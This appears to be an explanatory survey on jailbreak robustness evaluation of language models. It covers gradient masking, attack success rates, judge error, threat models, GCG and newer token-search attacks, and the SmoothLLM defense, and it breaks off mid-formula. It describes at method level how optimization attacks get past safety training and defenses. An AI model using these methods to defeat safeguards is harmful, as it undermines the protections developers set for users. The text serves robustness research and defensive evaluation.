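# Gradient masking and inflated robustness claims in language model safety defenses

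## How jailbreak robustness is measured and what gradient masking is

Gradient masking occurs when a defense makes gradients useless for finding adversarial inputs, even though those inputs still exist. An adversarial input is one altered on purpose to make a model fail. A gradient is a list of slopes, one for each number in the input, showing which small changes would push the model toward that failure. Many automated attacks follow those slopes. A defense that flattens or scrambles the slopes can stop such attacks without removing the weakness, so a researcher who tests only with these attacks will report more robustness than the model has.

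The term "gradient masking" comes from 2016 work on image classifiers. It now matters for large language models because researchers test defenses against their misuse in much the same way. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defenses. Most of the original papers had reported that almost no attack succeeded, but the new attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. Gradient masking could explain a gap like that, but so could original tests that used a weak search, a badly chosen attack objective or too narrow a view of what an attacker can do.

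### Safety training, jailbreaks and the attack success rate

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are units of text from a fixed vocabulary. It first turns each token into a vector called an embedding. Training on very large amounts of text enables a model to write about almost any subject, including some that its developer wants it to avoid. Developers therefore add safety training, often by having people or another model rate answers and adjusting the model toward the better-rated ones. *HarmBench* (Mazeika, Phan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual result as a refusal mechanism, in which the model identifies a request as harmful and declines it. Many developers also add filters that check the text going into or coming out of the model.

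A jailbreak is an input that gets a safety-trained model to produce content that its training taught it to refuse. It can be a request dressed up as fiction, a request in cipher, or a string of odd characters that a program found by searching. The usual measure of a model's resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful test requests for which an attack obtains a harmful answer. For a single harmful behavior *y*, Mazeika and colleagues write it as

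$$\mathrm{ASR}(y,g,f)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} c\big(f_T(x_i),\,y\big)$$

where *g* is the attack, which produces the test prompts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ; *f* is the model under attack, which replies to each prompt with *T* tokens; and *c* is the judge, which returns 1 if the reply exhibits the behavior and 0 if it does not. The formula is simple, but a change to the attack, the reply length or the judge will move the result even when nobody has touched the defense.

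HarmBench is a set of test requests with a fixed procedure for using them. It contains 510 harmful behaviors, 400 text-only and 110 with an image. They cover seven subject areas, including cybercrime, chemical and biological weapons, and copyright. Researchers may tune an attack or a defense on 100 of the behaviors and must leave the other 410 for the final test. In each run, the attack generates test prompts, the model answers them, and the judge grades the answers. The model always picks its most probable next token so that a repeat run gives the same answers.

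A reply counts as a success if the model plainly tried to do what the request asked, even if the resulting code would not run, because the test measures willingness, not skill. The length of the reply is also fixed. With the phrase-matching judges common in earlier work, changing the length alone could shift ASR by up to 30%, so many older figures cannot be compared.

Mazeika and colleagues ran 18 attacks against 33 models and defenses, all from before 2025. Every attack did badly against at least one model, and every model was vulnerable to at least one attack. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) still found uneven results. Plain harmful requests drew no harmful answers from four of seven models, while requests hidden in ciphers, unusual character sets or foreign languages had some success against all seven. An ASR therefore applies only to a particular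 attack on a particular model, and a low ASR means little unless the reader knows which attack produced it.

Measured robustness also depends on how researchers count repeated attempts. *CASCADE Against Jailbreaks* (2026) lists three conventions in current use: the average success over all attempts, success if any of *N* attempts works, and success if any of several variants of the attack works. If each attempt has an independent 10% chance of success, the first convention gives 10%, while the second, with twenty attempts, gives about 88%. *Jailbreak Transferability Emerges from Shared Representations* (2025) points out that a single sampled reply is a poor basis for either number, since a model can answer the same prompt differently each time. For a safety claim, the any-of-*N* figure is usually the relevant one because a real attacker can try again.

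### Who decides that an attack worked

The judge is the model or person who decides whether an answer counts as harmful. Because these tests are so large, the judge is nearly always a model, and its mistakes directly affect the ASR. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), a thesis, compares six automated judges with the majority vote of three experts. A rule-based judge wrongly flagged 23% of the harmless answers, and a small fine-tuned classifier missed 74% of the jailbreaks. The thesis recommends a judge with few false alarms, even if that lowers every attack's score. This is a cautious choice for showing that an attack works, but it can inflate claims that a defense works, since every jailbreak the judge misses makes the defense look better.

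Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, measured both kinds of error on 596 answers with human labels. A purpose-built classifier had a precision of 0.835 (the share of flagged answers that were harmful) and a recall of 0.974 (the share of harmful answers that it flagged). Three general chat models acting as judges had a precision of 0.81 to 0.94 but a recall of 0.06 to 0.65. Such errors can also make similar models look different. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* reports ASRs of 16.8% and 40.8% for two versions of Meta's Llama 3 model with a rule-based judge, but 17.2% and 18.4% with a judge that assessed the content of the answers.

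*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) reports the most pessimistic result. It audited four widely used judges using 6,642 human labels for answers that five attack methods drew from four open models, and the judges did only slightly better than chance on average. Attacks that sample a very large number of replies also score higher because of false alarms, since each extra reply is another chance for one. In one comparison, such an attack had the highest ASR, but it had the lowest after the researchers multiplied each score by the judge's precision. Pooling several judges did not fix the problem.

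That finding is limited because the human raters, to save effort, saw only answers that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. The audit is therefore good evidence about false alarms but weak evidence about missed jailbreaks. Judges would presumably look better on an ordinary mix of answers that includes many plain refusals. Judge error is also a separate problem from a failed search, since it can raise or lower a score and a better attack will not correct it.

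### What the attacker may know and do

A threat model is the evaluator's set of assumptions about what the attacker knows, sees and changes, and what resources the attacker uses. Nasr and colleagues distinguish three levels of access. A white-box attacker has the model's weights (its learned parameters), can observe its internal states and can compute gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and see the outputs. Some black-box attackers see the model's scores for every possible next token, while the most restricted see only the finished text.

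Besides access, an evaluation has to specify whether the attacker may rewrite the whole prompt or only add text at the end, how many tokens may change, whether images are allowed, and whether the model must produce one exact string or any harmful answer counts, according to Schwinn, Dobre and colleagues (2023) in *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models*. They warn that the narrower a threat model is, the more likely a defense is to break when the threat model is loosened.

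Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* that white-box tests permit the strongest attacks and so give the closest estimate of a defense's real strength. This is a good reason to run them even on a model that users can reach only through a website, where such tests can seem unrealistic. They also cite Kerckhoffs's principle, an old rule of cryptography that a system should stay secure even when the enemy knows its design.

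Researchers disagree about how many resources to assume an attacker has. Nasr and colleagues assume ample computing power and do not consider a defense secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. Schwinn and colleagues (2025) would specify the resources an attack requires in the threat model, since real attackers have limits. The two views are compatible if a paper reports these requirements separately from robustness. The problem arises when an evaluator calls a defense robust because an attack that used few resources failed.

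### How a gradient guides the search

In formal terms, testing robustness means looking for the worst case. Schwinn and colleagues write it as

$$\delta^*(x)=\max_{\tilde{x}\,\in\, C(x)} d_{\text{out}}\big(f(x),f(\tilde{x})\big)$$

Here *x* is the original input, *C*(*x*) is the set of altered inputs that the threat model allows, and *d*ₒᵤₜ measures how much the model's output changes. Finding the exact maximum is computationally intractable for most practical networks, so evaluators run an attack, which searches for a large change but is not guaranteed to find the largest.

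Images show most clearly how the search works. To a computer a picture is a list of numbers, one for the brightness of each color at each point. The attacker picks a loss, a number that grows as the classifier's answer gets worse, and computes its gradient with respect to the picture. The gradient gives, for every number in the list, the direction in which a small change would raise the loss. The attacker then moves every number a little in its own direction,

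$$x_{k+1}=x_k+\alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x\,\ell(x_k,y)\big)$$

where ℓ is the loss, *y* is the correct label and α is the size of the step. If the picture has drifted further from the original than the threat model allows, the attacker pulls it back, and then repeats the whole procedure. A color picture of 299 by 299 points contains 268,203 numbers. One gradient computation supplies all 268,203 slopes together, whereas testing the numbers one at a time would take as many runs of the model. An attacker without a usable gradient has lost that shortcut, although the damaging picture is still there to find.

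Gradients are harder to use in attacks on text because an attacker can't change a token by a small amount. Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), the best-known white-box attack on language models, uses gradients to shortlist token swaps and then tests them.

### Gradient masking in image classifiers

*Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues, 2016) introduced the term "gradient masking" for defenses that produce a model without useful gradients. Its simplest example is the nearest-neighbor classifier, which gives a picture the label of the most similar picture in its training set. The classifier's output jumps from one label to another, so an attacker has no slope to follow. But pictures that fool a smoothed version of the classifier often fool the original too.

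They then tested a handwritten-digit classifier protected by defensive distillation, which trains a network on the softened class probabilities of an earlier network. A one-step gradient attack computed directly on the defended network failed. The researchers next queried the defended network and trained a substitute network on the labels it returned. The substitute had normal gradients, and adversarial images made with them fooled the defended network at every defense setting tried, so the network had been vulnerable all along. Papernot and McDaniel (2017), in *Extending Defensive Distillation*, later agreed that the method destroys the gradients that some attacks need "instead of reducing the model's error".

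Another experiment in the 2016 paper shows that masking can be partial. The researchers trained a classifier on adversarial pictures with small changes (0.15 on a scale where brightness runs from 0 to 1) and attacked it with changes of 0.3. The direct attack succeeded 10.12% of the time and the attack through a substitute 38.54%, so much of the classifier's apparent protection was masking. When they trained with changes of 0.3 instead, the two rates were 0.91% and 1.31%, so the substitute revealed almost no additional weakness at that attack strength.

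Goodfellow (2018), in *Gradient Masking Causes CLEVER to Overestimate Adversarial Perturbation Size*, explains that a gradient can become useless because it is too small, points the wrong way or is too noisy. In his example, the input to any vulnerable classifier is first rounded with *h*(*x*) = ceil(*cx*)/*c*, where *c* = 255 gives about as many brightness levels as an ordinary digital picture has. The rounding is nearly invisible and leaves the classifier as fragile as before. But *h* is flat except where it jumps from one level to the next, so the gradient of the combined system is zero almost everywhere, and a test that relies on sampled gradients will rate it as highly robust.

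Gradient masking can easily arise by accident, as *Adversarial Risk and the Dangers of Evaluating Against Weak Attacks* (2018) notes. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes a recent case. Networks trained on images from voting ballots became so confident that their outputs were often exactly 0 or 1, and the limited precision of computer arithmetic then reduced the gradients to zero. Modifying the loss function made the attack work again.

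*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) defines obfuscated gradients as gradient masking caused by a defense's design. It divides them into three forms, a classification that researchers still use.

Shattered gradients are missing or incorrect because the defense contains a step without a usable derivative, such as rounding, or because its arithmetic is unstable. To get around this, an attacker can run the real defense forward but replace the problematic step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient.

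Stochastic gradients come from defenses that make random choices each time they run, so a gradient computed on one run misleads the attacker on the next. Attackers counter this with expectation over transformation (EOT), which averages the attack loss or gradient over those random choices.

Vanishing or exploding gradients appear when a defense passes the input through a long loop of computation. The slopes of the stages multiply, so fifty stages with a slope of one half shrink the gradient to less than a millionth of a billionth of its original size. An attacker can avoid differentiating through the loop by using reparameterization, a change of variables that allows a search over inputs the loop would leave unchanged.

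Athalye and colleagues then examined nine defenses from papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks broke six of them completely and one partially, under the threat model each paper had set. The table gives one example of each form.

| Form | Defense | Accuracy under the original attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
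|---|---|---|---|
| Shattered | Coding each brightness value as a row of ones and zeros, plus adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
| Stochastic | Random resizing and padding of the picture | 32.8% | 0% |
| Vanishing or exploding | Moving the picture toward more probable ones with a generative model | 46% | 9% |

The 30% in the top row is lower than the roughly 50% that adversarial training achieved without the special coding. The countermeasures are also not strictly matched to the forms, since the attack in the bottom row used a differentiable substitute. The remaining two of the nine defenses trained on adversarial examples, and Athalye and colleagues could not lower the robustness claimed for either. Because a strong attack does not defeat every defense, surviving one is some evidence of robustness.

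How much a failed attack counts as evidence of robustness depends on what the attack could have found. Athalye and colleagues observe that one successful attack refutes a claim of robustness, but a failed attack doesn't show that others would fail too. To prove the claim, the defender needs to show that no attack permitted by the threat model can succeed. Mathematical certificates can provide such proof for some small models, but Schwinn and colleagues report that most methods scale badly and that language models make the difficulty worse. The evidence for language models is nearly always a list of attacks that did not work.

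### Four causes of an inflated score

An attack can fail even when a real attacker could find a working jailbreak. This failure usually has one of four causes, which look identical in a results table but need different remedies.

A defense masks gradients when it makes them useless to an attacker. For example, if the defense randomly changes characters in each prompt before the model reads it, an attacker who computes a gradient for one altered copy may learn little about the next.

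An attack can fail because its search is too crude or stops too early, even when the gradient is fine or the attack doesn't use one. Schwinn and colleagues recount that early text attacks in 2023 struggled to break safety-trained models, and that GCG succeeded later that year.

An attack can fail because it optimizes for the wrong objective, even when its search works. GCG normally uses a target-string objective, which means it searches for text that makes the model begin its answer with a chosen compliant phrase. A model that has learned to avoid the phrase can therefore appear robust to GCG and still comply in other words. In 2024, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model to make such openings improbable. GCG's success rate against it was 5.9%, compared with 31.8% for Meta's Llama 2 7B Chat, but the training helped less against attacks unlike GCG, such as those in which a second language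 model keeps rewording the request. This result is consistent with the wrong-objective explanation but doesn't prove it, because those attacks also differ from GCG in other ways. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues attacked twelve defenses, including three that also trained models on known attacks, and none of the three was robust.

A threat model is too narrow when it rules out something that a real attacker would do. One defense from 2023 checked every substring of the prompt for a harmful instruction, and its mathematical guarantee assumed that the attacker had to include one. Schwinn and colleagues avoided this assumption by replacing the harmful words with vague ones and letting an optimized string of characters supply the rest. In their demonstration, this produced a harmful answer without contradicting the guarantee, which didn't cover such prompts.

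In the strict sense, gradient masking occurs when a defense makes a model's gradients less useful to an attacker. Papers sometimes apply the term to any defense that looked strong and later broke, which obscures whether the defense interfered with the gradients or the evaluator chose a poor attack. These cases are especially easy to confuse in language models because tokens are discrete, so a gradient attack on text can fail even when no defense has masked the gradients.

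## Why gradient search over text is weak

A gradient describes the effect of small changes, but an attacker who edits a prompt has to swap whole tokens, and the effect of a swap may be very different from the gradient's estimate. Gradient attacks on text are therefore slow and unreliable even against an undefended model, and when one fails, weak search is often the reason.

### How tokens interrupt the gradient

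The model uses each token's number in the vocabulary to look up the token's embedding in a table. It then runs the embeddings through many layers of arithmetic and produces a probability for every possible next token. The attacker computes the loss from these probabilities.

The layers of arithmetic are smooth, so an attacker with the weights can compute how the loss would respond to a small change in any embedding. But the lookup that maps tokens to embeddings is discrete. Token 500 is no more similar to token 501 than to token 20,000, and there is no token 500.3. An attacker who follows the gradient anyway ends up with a vector between the embeddings of real tokens. This is enough for a test that optimizes embeddings directly, but an attacker can't type the vector into a chat window, and replacing it with the nearest real token may undo whatever the optimization achieved.

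Researchers recover part of the gradient with one-hot vectors. A one-hot vector has one entry for every token in the vocabulary, with a 1 for the token that is present and a 0 for all the others. Multiplying it by the embedding table gives the token's embedding, so the loss also has a slope with respect to each entry, including the zeros. Xu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *TAO-Attack*, derive that slope as

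$$g_{v,i}=\nabla_{e_i}\mathcal{L}\cdot e_v$$

where *e*ᵢ is the embedding now at position *i*, *e*ᵥ is the embedding of a candidate token *v*, and 𝓛 is the loss. A strongly negative value predicts that putting *v* at position *i* would lower the loss. For 20 positions and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, one gradient computation supplies all 640,000 slopes.

Each slope in the gradient predicts the effect of mixing a small amount of a new token into the old one. But the attacker has to replace the whole token, and the prediction may be wrong for a change that large.

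### Greedy Coordinate Gradient

GCG uses these slopes as hints and then checks them. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, introduced the method. It leaves the harmful request unchanged, appends a suffix, and searches for the suffix tokens that minimize

$$\mathcal{L}(x_{1:n})=-\log p\big(x^{*}_{n+1:n+H}\mid x_{1:n}\big)$$

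Here *x*₁:ₙ is the whole prompt, including the suffix, and *x*\* is the compliant phrase of *H* tokens that the attacker wants the answer to begin with. The loss approaches zero as the probability that the model begins with this phrase approaches one.

Zou and colleagues targeted only the opening of a harmful answer because a request has many possible answers and they wanted one suffix that works for many requests. Targeting only the first word would be too loose, since a suffix could make a cheerful first word more likely by telling the model to ignore the request and write a joke. They therefore chose a phrase that agrees to the request and repeats it, expecting that a model that has started to comply will usually continue.

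Each step of the search has four parts:

1. Compute the slope of the loss with respect to every one-hot entry in the suffix.
2. For each position, shortlist the *k* tokens whose slopes predict the largest fall in the loss (the "top-*k*").
3. Draw a random batch of single-token swaps from these shortlists and run the model on each resulting prompt to get its true loss.
4. Make the swap with the lowest true loss, then start again from the new suffix.

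The gradient matters only in the first two parts. The rest is trial and error, and the published algorithm makes the best swap in the batch even if it raises the loss.

Gradient search tests very few of the possible suffixes. A vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens allows 32,000²⁰ suffixes of 20 tokens, or roughly 10⁹⁰. Nasr and colleagues quote a GCG budget of 500 steps of 512 queries, which tests 256,000 suffixes. That is fewer than the roughly 640,000 alternatives produced by changing a single token of one suffix.

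GCG differs only slightly from AutoPrompt, a 2020 method that picks one position in advance and tests replacements there. GCG spreads the same number of tests over all positions. Zou and colleagues compared the two with GBDA and PEZ, which run ordinary gradient descent on a continuous version of the prompt. Each method had 500 steps to optimize 20 tokens. One task was to make the model output an exact harmful string, and the other was to get it to make any real attempt to fulfill a harmful request.

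| Search method | Exact string, Vicuna 7B | Exact string, Llama 2 7B Chat | Harmful request, Vicuna 7B | Harmful request, Llama 2 7B Chat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GBDA | 0% | 0% | 4% | 0% |
| PEZ | 0% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| AutoPrompt | 25% | 3% | 95% | 45% |
| GCG | 88% | 57% | 99% | 56% |

The exact-string task gives the cleaner comparison because success requires a verbatim match, so judge error cannot affect the result. Llama 2's measured ASR rose from 3% to 57% when the attacker stopped fixing the position in advance, although the model itself had not changed. An evaluator who had only GBDA and PEZ would have found no weakness in it.

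### What the gradient gets wrong

A one-dimensional example shows why GCG has to test its candidates. Suppose each embedding is a single number *e*, the loss is (*e* − 1)², and the current token is at *e* = 0. The loss there is 1 and its slope is −2, so the linear estimate of the loss for any other token is 1 − 2*e*. Suppose also that there are two candidates to replace the current token.

| Candidate token | Loss predicted by the gradient | True loss |
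|---|---|---|
| *e* = 3 | −5 | 4 |
| *e* = 1.2 | −1.4 | 0.04 |

The gradient ranks the token at 3 above the token at 1.2, although swapping to 3 would quadruple the loss and swapping to 1.2 would almost eliminate it. The predicted loss is negative for both tokens, which is impossible because the loss is a square. The gradient's straight-line approximation matches the curve near 0 but not as far away as these tokens. An attacker modifying an image could move from 0 to 0.1, compute a new slope, and continue toward 1, but an attacker modifying text may have no token at 0.1 to move to.

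In this example, running the model on both candidates solves the problem, because the losses are 4 and 0.04 and the attack can keep the candidate with the lower loss. It also makes sense for GCG to draw its batch at random from the shortlists instead of taking the highest-ranked swaps, which may include the worst overshoots.

Real embeddings have many dimensions, which adds another source of error. The ranking multiplies how well a swap lines up with the downhill direction by how far it moves, so a long step in a mediocre direction can outrank a shorter step in a good one. Xu and colleagues therefore filter candidates by direction before considering distance, and report more successes in fewer steps. Their filter would not help in the example above, where both tokens lie in exactly the same direction from 0 and only computing the true loss reveals the overshoot.

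A large batch can compensate for a poor ranking. If one shortlisted swap in a hundred lowers the loss, 512 independent random tests have a more than 99% chance of finding at least one. However, this requires 512 runs of the model for each change of one token.

### A test with known solutions

Before GCG appeared, evaluators could not tell whether safety training had made models robust or the available attacks were too weak. *Are aligned neural networks adversarially aligned?* (Carlini, Nasr and colleagues, 2023) distinguished between these two explanations.

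In an ordinary first evaluation, two text attacks, GBDA and a stronger discrete method called ARCA, could change up to 30 tokens in a conversation to make a model produce a toxic phrase. When the changed tokens came after the user's question, ARCA succeeded 84% of the time on GPT-2, which had no chat or safety training, but only 8% of the time on Vicuna, which had been fine-tuned to avoid such output. GBDA succeeded 1% of the time on Vicuna. On these figures alone, Vicuna's training looked like an effective defense.

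The researchers then built test problems with known solutions. They took passages from Wikipedia, put a very large number of short token sequences in front of each, and recorded the next token that GPT-2 produced. For some passages, the next token was nearly always the same. After "Barack", for example, the model would almost always write "Obama", but an open bracket in the context could make it close the bracket instead. The researchers chose passages where an alternative like this appeared about once in a million tries, and tested whether each attack could find an input that produced it. Brute force had already found one, so an attack that failed had missed a solution that existed.

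ARCA solved 11.1% of the problems and GBDA 3.1%. Even when the attacks could change ten times as many tokens as the known solution needed, ARCA still solved only 30.6% and GBDA 9.5%.

In this test, ARCA and GBDA failed most of the time even when success was possible, so a failure by either was almost no evidence of robustness. The test did not measure safety directly, because the target tokens were harmless and GPT-2 had no safety training to overcome. Carlini and colleagues used GPT-2 because brute force on a larger model would have taken too much compute, and they argued that attacks that fail on such an easy model are unlikely to succeed on a harder one.

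Attacks through images gave the opposite result. Some language models also accept pictures, which a vision network converts into vectors that the language model processes alongside its token embeddings. The loss is a smooth function of the pixel brightness values. Carlini and colleagues started from random pictures and ran up to 500 steps of projected gradient descent, the repeated small-step method used on image classifiers. The attack succeeded 100% of the time against every system they tested.

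One of those systems, Mini GPT-4, contained an unmodified copy of Vicuna, the model that had resisted the text attacks. Vicuna's safety training therefore hadn't removed the harmful behavior, and some vectors could bring it out. But a picture may produce vectors that no sequence of words can match, so the result didn't prove that a text jailbreak existed. Carlini and colleagues therefore only conjectured that a better text attack might succeed where the current ones had failed. GCG confirmed this for Vicuna the following month, producing harmful answers to 99 of 100 requests. The two papers set somewhat different tasks, so 8% and 99% aren't directly comparable, but the gap is far too large for the difference in tasks alone to explain.

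### Whether weak search protects a model

GCG could break undefended models, but it required a lot of computation. Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, estimated that it took five to six orders of magnitude more computation than attacks on image classifiers, where a single gradient computation can be enough. They suggested that this difference might make simple defenses more useful for language models than they had been for images.

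Jain and colleagues argue that the compute an attack requires should be part of the threat model. A defense that adds another requirement, such as fluent wording, forces the search to satisfy two goals at once. On images, where the attacker can adjust hundreds of thousands of numbers, gradient descent usually satisfies both. GCG can change only a few tokens, and in their experiments it could not both jailbreak a model and get its text past a perplexity filter. They conclude that a defense that multiplies the compute required has practical value even if a successful attack still exists.

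They also questioned whether white-box robustness is the right standard. Anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training by fine-tuning, so they don't need a jailbreak. For a commercial service, the more realistic attacker doesn't know the weights or the details of the filters, which makes a compute-heavy search even harder.

Slow search also hurts defenders. The strongest known defense for image classifiers is adversarial training, which generates new attacks at every training step. Jain and colleagues couldn't do this with GCG because a single attack string could take hours to produce. They trained on harmful prompts written by people instead, and GCG still succeeded at least 95% of the time.

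The reply to Jain and colleagues is that the difficulty comes from the limits of current optimizers. A defense may leave in place a jailbreak that GCG can't find but a later method finds easily. Carlini and colleagues' test supports this reply, since two leading optimizers missed solutions that existed. For the same reason, Nasr and colleagues don't count the computation an attack requires as security unless it is on the scale of cryptography, where breaking a good cipher would take more computation than current technology can deliver.

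Jain and colleagues wrote that the weakness of text optimizers might or might not change rapidly, and that a much better optimizer would return language model security to a state more like that of computer vision. The disagreement is therefore partly about how much text optimizers would improve, for which there was no evidence yet in 2023.

### Gradient descent on mixtures of tokens

One way to improve these attacks was to return to ordinary gradient descent, which had performed very badly in GBDA and PEZ. *Attacking Large Language Models with Projected Gradient Descent* (Geisler, Wollschläger and colleagues, 2024) lets each position in the suffix hold a mixture of tokens, such as 70% of one and 30% of another, with non-negative shares that add up to 1. Because the shares can change by small amounts, the attacker can follow the gradient just as when attacking an image.

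Each step changes the shares to lower the loss, then corrects them so that they again add up to 1. A further correction pushes each mixture toward a small number of tokens, since it would be hard to choose one from an even blend of thousands. The attack then takes the token with the largest share at each position, runs the model on the resulting text, and keeps the best text found so far, so it ends with something a user could type, unlike an attack in embedding space.

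On Vicuna 7B, the method reached an attack success rate of 87% after 60 seconds, against 83% for GCG and 40% for GBDA. Across the three small models tested, it matched GCG with as little as a tenth of the computation. Most of the gain over GBDA came from how the method represents mixtures, so the earlier failures were due to particular algorithms and did not show that gradient descent is useless on text.

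The timings somewhat favor the new method because Geisler and colleagues attacked 25 prompts in parallel and divided the time among them, while limited memory forced them to give GCG a smaller batch than usual. They also identified jailbreaks by matching phrases, which is error-prone. GBDA's 40% shows the risk of relying on a single result, since Zou and colleagues had measured 4% for it on a Vicuna model of the same size. Zou and colleagues ran GBDA for 500 steps, whereas Geisler and colleagues ran it for 60 seconds after trying more than 100 combinations of settings.

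These results weaken but don't overturn the case for relying on the amount of computation an attacker needs. A tenfold speedup removes only one of the five or six orders of magnitude that Jain and colleagues described. Geisler and colleagues also concede that real text remains much harder to optimize than mixtures. On one example, their method narrowed the choice at each position from about 65,000 tokens to 10, but it could still run for many steps without finding a better prompt. They tested no defenses, so their experiment doesn't show whether the faster search would get past a filter that had stopped GCG.

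GCG ran at about 0.3 steps per second on one data-center processor in these tests, so 500 steps would take less than half an hour, or perhaps an hour with a full-sized batch. That is far longer than an attack on an image classifier takes, but it is a trivial amount of time for anyone with a serious reason to break a model.

### Discrete optimizers since GCG

Other researchers kept GCG's method of swapping real tokens but changed other parts of the attack, and *Breadth Beats Depth* (2026) lists several examples. I-GCG uses different target phrases, starts from better suffixes and can change more than one token per step. AmpleGCG trains a separate model on successful suffixes to generate new ones quickly. DSN adds a refusal penalty to the loss. *Breadth Beats Depth* keeps the same local search but runs several short searches and continues the most promising, which reduces the risk of spending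 the whole budget on a bad start.

The improvements can be large. Xu and colleagues compared ten methods on three small models from 2023. On Llama 2 7B Chat, GCG succeeded on 54% of requests, while I-GCG and their own method, TAO-Attack, both succeeded on 100%. A defender who tested only with GCG would have concluded that the model resisted nearly half of the requests, even though better attacks could jailbreak it on all of them.

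It is less clear that better search caused the improvement. MAC, which adds momentum to GCG so that each step also uses earlier gradients, scored 56% on Llama 2, only two points more than GCG. I-GCG and TAO-Attack, which both reached 100%, changed the objective as well as the search. Xu and colleagues observed that a model attacked with GCG sometimes gives the target phrase and then refuses anyway, or continues with harmless content. TAO-Attack therefore penalizes refusals first and, once the target phrase appears, penalizes continuations that don't answer the request. These results suggest that a badly chosen objective limited GCG on Llama 2 at least as much as weak search did, although the table alone can't separate the effects of the two changes.

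A cleaner experiment would hold the search constant and change only the objective. *REINFORCE Adversarial Attacks on Large Language Models* (2025) describes a suitable attack, which keeps projected gradient descent on mixtures of tokens but computes the loss from several replies sampled from the model at each step. If this version succeeds on a model where descent toward a fixed phrase fails, the search was adequate and the objective caused the failure.

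The position of the added tokens matters too. GCG normally puts them at the end of the prompt. In *SlotGCG*, Jeong, Jeong and colleagues (2026) inserted five tokens at every possible position in 50 harmful prompts and ran a short GCG search at each. The end was never the position with the lowest loss. This is only weak evidence against the end position, because even an average position would seldom have the lowest loss among so many. Their full attack is better evidence, since it places tokens where the model's attention to them is strongest and raised ASR by an average of 14% over methods based on GCG. An evaluation that allows changes only at the end of the prompt imposes a limit that most real attackers don't face, and it may also make the search harder.

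Progress is difficult to measure, Ben-Tov and Sharif (2026) explain in *TROPT*, because developers regularly claim that their new optimizers beat older ones but test them on different models, with different settings and often with a new objective added. *TROPT* is a software framework that separates the model, the loss and the optimizer, so that researchers can change one and keep the others fixed. Ben-Tov and Sharif used it to compare 14 optimizers with equal computing budgets and found that some little-used methods outperform the current defaults. They also note that common benchmarks for defenses have been slow to adopt stronger attacks, which risks a false sense of security.

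The evidence since 2023 favors the reply to Jain and colleagues on the main point. GCG's failures reflected its own limits, and better methods have since found jailbreaks that it missed. But Jain and colleagues were right that text would remain difficult for gradient-based attacks in particular. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues still called these attacks unreliable on text. They generally recommended methods that work on the text itself, such as reinforcement learning, in which a language model proposes prompts and learns from their scores, or genetic search, which repeatedly alters the best prompts found so far. These methods don't need the defended model's gradients, so a defense can't stop them by making those gradients hard to follow.

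## Random changes to the prompt

A suffix from GCG usually works only in its exact form, so a defender can try to break it by altering the text before the model reads it. Robey, Wong and colleagues (2023) tested this in *SmoothLLM* by changing random characters in suffixes optimized against undefended copies of Vicuna and Llama 2. Unaltered, the suffixes had an attack success rate (ASR) of 98% on Vicuna and 51% on Llama 2. Changing 5% to 20% of the characters at least halved the ASR in nearly every case. With some kinds of change, altering 10% of the characters brought it below 1%.

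SmoothLLM, the defense they based on this finding, works around an existing model without retraining it:

1. Make *N* copies of the user's prompt.
2. Randomly change *q* percent of the characters in each copy. The changes can fall anywhere in the prompt, since the defense has no way of knowing whether there is a suffix or where it starts.
3. Send every copy to the model and have a judge label each answer harmful or harmless.
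4. Take a majority vote. If more than half of the answers are harmful, return one of the harmful answers. Otherwise, return one of the harmless ones.

Robey and colleagues tried three kinds of change: replacing scattered characters ("swap"), replacing a run of neighboring characters ("patch") and adding new characters ("insert"). With swaps and more than six copies, GCG's ASR fell below 1% on both Vicuna and Llama 2. With only two copies and 10% of the characters swapped, it fell from 98% to 13.9% on Vicuna and from 52% to 3.1% on Llama 2.

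The paper's main figure makes the defense look better than these results do. For that figure, Robey and colleagues ran the defense with many combinations of *N* and *q* and plotted the best one for each model. They report that PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request, became 29 times less successful against GPT-3.5. In another comparison, they fixed the settings at ten copies and 5% of characters, and PAIR's ASR on GPT-3.5 fell from 76% to 12%, a factor of about six. Choosing the settings after seeing the results probably explains part of the difference between the two reductions.

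### The arithmetic of the vote

With ten copies, an attacker needs at least six harmful answers, because a tie goes to the defender. Suppose a jailbreak survives each set of random changes with probability *p*. Its chance of winning the vote is

$$P(\text{win})=\sum_{t=6}^{10}\binom{10}{t}p^{t}(1-p)^{10-t}$$

| Chance of surviving in one copy | Chance of winning the vote |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.015% |
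| 0.3 | 4.7% |
| 0.5 | 38% |
| 0.6 | 63% |
| 0.8 | 97% |

The vote nearly always stops a jailbreak that the random changes break in most copies, but it raises the success rate of one that survives in most copies. A jailbreak that survives in 80% of copies would succeed 80% of the time against a single copy, but it succeeds 97% of the time against ten. Adding more copies would make the first kind of jailbreak succeed even less often and the second kind even more often.

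The table applies to one prompt at a time, so it can't be used to predict how often an attack wins the vote from its average ASR across prompts. For example, if an attack survives every change on half of the requests and none on the other half, its average ASR is 0.5, but it wins 50% of its votes, not the 38% that the table gives for 0.5.

### What the guarantee assumes

SmoothLLM also has a mathematical guarantee, which relies on an assumption about the attack. Robey and colleagues call a suffix *S* "*k*-unstable" if

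$$\mathrm{JB}\big(\mathrm{LLM}([G;S'])\big)=0 \iff d_H(S,S')\ge k$$

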